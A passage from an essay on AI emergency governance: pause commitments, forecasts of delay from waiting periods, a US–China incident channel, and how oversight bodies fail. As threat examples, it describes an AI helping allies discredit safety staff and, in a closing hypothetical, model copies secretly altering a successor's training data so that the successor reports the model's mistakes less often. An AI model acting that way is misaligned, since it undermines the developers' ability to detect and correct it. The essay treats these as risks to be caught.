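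Anthropic's 2024 policy had a similar exception, because the company reasoned that it would add little to the danger if a careless rival had already created it. Anthropic promised to acknowledge the overall risk and to press the US government to regulate. Its February 2026 revision dropped the promise to pause. Google DeepMind argued in its February 2025 framework that its protections would do much less good unless other developers adopted similar ones.

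The reasoning behind these clauses is respectable, but they take effect in a race, when people inside a company may be least likely to question one another. They also let the company judge whether its rival is really so careless. Requiring the agreement of someone with no stake in the race, such as a government evaluator, would keep the exception but make it harder to abuse.

AI companies publish less about their emergency plans than about their thresholds. In its 2024 policy, Anthropic committed to writing and rehearsing procedures for pausing training, responding to stolen weights and restricting a model that people had learned to misuse. Staff performance in those exercises would be better evidence of readiness than the commitment is, but companies rarely publish such results.

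### Anthropic's delay and its 14-day wait

Anthropic tried two slower procedures in November 2026. For one, it postponed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a very large body of data, by at least six weeks. The start moved from November to January, mainly to improve the security of the model's weights and the quality of its alignment, according to Amodei's explanation, reproduced in the LessWrong post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). No incident had prompted the delay. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic would extend the delay if necessary.

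Under the other procedure, Anthropic waits 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research meant to make future models more capable. Amodei wants the law to require a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and to let a qualified agency extend it.

Forecasters have estimated how long these measures would delay more capable AI. Lifland reports results from the AI Futures Project's takeoff model. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses a version of the same model, so its figures are more a check on the calculation than independent evidence.

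| Measure | Estimate by | Expected postponement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Six-week pretraining delay | Lifland | Dangerous capabilities: 2 to 3 days |
| 14-day wait throughout a takeoff | Lifland | Full automation of AI research: about 2 weeks; of nearly all white-collar work: about 4 weeks |
| 14-day wait | Gould and Bostock | Superintelligence: 37 days |
| 60- to 90-day wait | Lifland | Full automation of AI research: about 2 months; of nearly all white-collar work: 3.5 to 5 months |
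| 60-day wait | Gould and Bostock | Superintelligence: 126 days |

Lifland's figures are medians with wide uncertainty, and he thinks the pretraining figure is slightly too low. That figure is small, at most about 7 percent of the delay itself, because Anthropic's other research continues. Similarly, researchers can keep using the previous model during a waiting period, and it is only slightly worse. Repeated waits add up because each improvement has to go through a wait before it can contribute to the next improvement.

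Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, says the 14-day offer is so inadequate that it nearly left him speechless. He compares the race to driving near the Grand Canyon in thick fog, where the only safe course is to stop the car. He assumes for the sake of argument that six more generations of Claude separate the start of the takeoff from a critical level of capability, in which case six 14-day waits would add up to 84 days.

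These estimates measure how much later powerful AI would arrive, not whether leaders would take better advice in the meantime. Two weeks is long enough for evaluators to question a model, compare its answers with its records and write down their disagreements before the model affects its successors. Anthropic's stated commitment does not tie the wait to any such review, and the company itself judges which models advance the frontier. Requiring the wait to continue until an embedded evaluator has reported to the board would add almost no burden and would ensure that the delay was used for consultation.

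Anthropic's pretraining delay is slight evidence against the idea that developers would fall back on familiar responses, since a developer would normally start the next run. Amodei calls the six-week delay "very substantial" when American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But Anthropic chose to delay when nothing had gone wrong, so the decision shows little about what its leaders would do if they were frightened.

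### Agreements kept in a drawer

Because governments negotiate slowly, Chatham House recommends drafting agreements before anyone needs them. Its example is an American-led amendment to limit hydrofluorocarbons, a group of powerful greenhouse gases. The text was ready years before countries agreed to it in Kigali in 2016. Such a draft needs a fixed scope and fixed duties, some provisions that governments can adapt to the particular crisis, and an existing body that can enforce it.

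An AI version might require all signatories to stop comparable research for ten days and exchange technical findings if any country's developer loses control of a model. Governments would only have to agree now on what the words mean, without accepting the obligation, and this would spare them an argument over definitions later. Chatham House acknowledges that having a draft does not create the will to use it.

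The tools for verifying such a pause are also missing. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that the world lacks the technical and governance tools to slow AI development deliberately. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build those tools. One signatory, Shengjia Zhao, warned that a bad implementation could make things worse.

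#### The channel between Washington and Beijing

During Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September, the United States and China agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements. The American text uses the term "SI incidents" and the Chinese one "AI incidents," but SI, or super intelligence, is President Trump's preferred name for AI in general. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) confirms the agreement from the Chinese side, and ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the two countries will also speed up work on military crisis communications.

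The quoted announcements do not specify which incidents qualify, who answers or how quickly. Those details matter more for an AI channel than they did for the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow. An AI incident is harder to define than a missile launch. A company that notices strange behavior in its own model may not know for a week whether it has an incident, and officials may hesitate to tell a rival about a weakness in the country's best model.

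A channel can still counter narrowing in a way few domestic arrangements can. American leaders who feared that China was about to overtake them could ask Chinese leaders directly, and Chinese leaders could offer evidence that they had paused too, though either side might lie. RAND's players wanted a private line to Beijing set up before a crisis, and they would at least have found that one had been agreed.

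### How prepared arrangements fail

#### Leaders can go around them

On November 17, 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors removed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. They had the legal power to do this because a nonprofit board controlled the company, so that the company could put its mission ahead of profit. But more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's biggest investor, which had offered them jobs. Within five days Altman was back in charge, and three of the four directors who had voted against him were leaving the board.

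A board's formal authority gives it little power if the staff and investors side with the chief executive. Anthropic's trustees could face the same difficulty. They can choose directors, but the founders have most of the remaining votes and presumably much of the employees' loyalty.

OpenAI's old board was created to check one person's power, but it seems to have consulted very few people before firing Altman. A law firm reviewed the firing for the new directors, and OpenAI published a summary in March 2024. According to the summary, the old board acted within its authority but in a hurry, without a full inquiry, without warning important stakeholders and without letting Altman respond. The new directors owed their seats to the old board's defeat, so their summary deserves some caution.

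During a takeoff, an AI system could also help people bypass a body set up in advance. In the scenario that Wasil and colleagues describe, the AI system is politically skilled and helps its allies in the company argue for more power and discredit people who want stronger safety measures. The safety committee would still formally exist but would lose every argument.

A rule is harder to bypass when someone outside the organization has to carry it out. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments work with data center operators on ways to pause particular AI research jobs. If a cloud provider needed a safety committee's signature before restarting a job, an executive could not restart it by ignoring the committee. But most large developers own or control some of their computing power, so this check would cover only the computing power they rent from others.

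#### The plan can be for the wrong emergency

A rehearsed plan is a familiar response, so staff may apply it to a threat it wasn't designed for. Suppose a company practices for the theft of its model, and the plan cuts access from 200 people to 20. If monitoring later suggests that the model is deceiving its developers and staff apply the same plan, they will shut out most of the people who might have caught the deception.

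The US government may be making a similar mistake. Hersman argues that its preparations after Mythos concentrate on hacking, although the next alarm could be about biological weapons. Biology has fewer known cases of misuse than hacking does, and government and industry have no established channel for it. Officials who had spent six months rehearsing for a cyberattack might be slow to notice that little of their plan applied to a biological threat.

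A plan for a fast takeoff should specify who decides and whom they must consult, but leave open what they decide, because a list of people is useful in more emergencies than a list of actions. The list may still lack the expertise needed, for example if it has eight security experts and no biologist, so the plan should also let anyone in the group add an expert. For the first few hours, it makes sense to set an action in advance if staff can reverse it, such as pausing a training run.

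#### Emergency powers can stay

Chatham House wants governments to prepare emergency powers that start automatically under defined conditions. Officials could demand data from companies and temporarily restrict their operations, subject to courts, scrutiny and strict transparency. Chan and colleagues warn that a government could misuse such a power to slow research at every company except the one it favors.

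Expiry dates are the usual protection against emergency powers becoming permanent, but how well they work depends on who can renew the power. Under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, an American national emergency ends after a year unless the president extends it. President Carter declared one over Iran in November 1979, and presidents renewed it every year through at least 2025. Since a Supreme Court decision in 1983, Congress has needed either the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses to end an emergency. An emergency power over AI would be more likely to expire if extending it required a vote by people other than its holder.

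Sharing the authority to order a pause raises another problem, because the number of people who must agree affects both missed dangers and false alarms. Suppose three people judge an alert independently, and each would fail to act on a real danger 20 percent of the time. If any one of them can order a pause, the danger goes unanswered only when all three fail, which happens 0.8 percent of the time. If all three must agree, it goes unanswered when even one fails, which happens about 49 percent of the time. But letting any one person order a pause produces more false alarms. If each would wrongly order one in 5 percent of harmless cases, about 14 percent of those cases would lead to a pause.

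The percentages are invented, and real colleagues influence one another, so their mistakes would not be independent. But the asymmetry is real, and it is a reason to let one person start a short pause while requiring several people to agree before anyone extends it or restarts the work early. Several people should also have to agree before anyone takes an action that can't be undone, such as publishing a model's weights or attacking a foreign data center.

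### One alert in two companies

Two hypothetical developers have the same model and equally capable staff, and each uses the model to help train its successor. At 2 a.m. on a Saturday, monitoring shows that copies of the model have been changing the successor's training data without permission. Nobody knows why, but the changes make the successor less likely to report the older model's mistakes.

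The unprepared company has good engineers and a general policy of taking safety seriously. The prepared company has four rules:

1. The engineer on duty may pause any training run for 24 hours.
2. A duty officer must then call a fixed list of people, including an embedded evaluator.
3. Restarting early requires both the chief executive and the head of the board's safety committee.
4. The pause ends after 24 hours unless two of three people extend it: the chief executive, the committee's head and the evaluator.

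| Hours after the alert | Unprepared company | Prepared company |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | The engineer on duty takes the changes for corrupted data, restores a backup and lets training continue. | The engineer takes the changes for corrupted data too, but pauses the run because the rule allows it. |
| 1 | The engineer sends a message to a manager, who is asleep. | The duty officer calls the research, security and safety leads and the evaluator. All of them get the same records. |
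| 4 | Training continues. | The evaluator asks for older records, which nobody had planned to check. |
| 8 | The manager reads the message and tells the head of research. | The older records contain similar changes from two weeks before, so a one-time fault looks unlikely. |
| 11 | Three executives hold a call. The head of safety is on leave, and nobody knows who the deputy is. | The chief executive hears the research lead argue for restarting and the safety lead argue against it. |
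| 14 | News arrives that a rival will release a better model on Monday. A lawyer advises the executives to put less in writing. | The same news arrives. The chief executive wants to restart, but the head of the safety committee refuses. |
| 18 | The executives approve a filter that blocks this kind of change. | The team questions separate copies of the model and gets conflicting explanations. |
| 24 | The alerts have stopped, and the executives take this as a sign that the filter works. | The evaluator and the committee's head extend the pause for three days. The chief executive votes against it and records why. |
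| 36 | A researcher who doubts the explanation looks for someone outside the company to tell and gives up. | The company tells its government contact what it knows and what it does not. |
| 48 | The successor is still learning from data that the model changed before the first alert. | Nobody can yet explain the changes, but the successor has learned nothing more from them. |

The prepared company's chief executive was as worried about the rival as the other company's executives were, and would have made the same choice if the rules had allowed it. A different head of the safety committee might have agreed to restart at hour 14, and the result would then have been just as bad, even though more people would have heard the chief executive's case.

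If the cause had been an ordinary software fault, the unprepared company would have fixed it in the first hour. The prepared company would have lost at least part of a day's training just before a rival's release, and its engineers might have been more reluctant to pause the next run.
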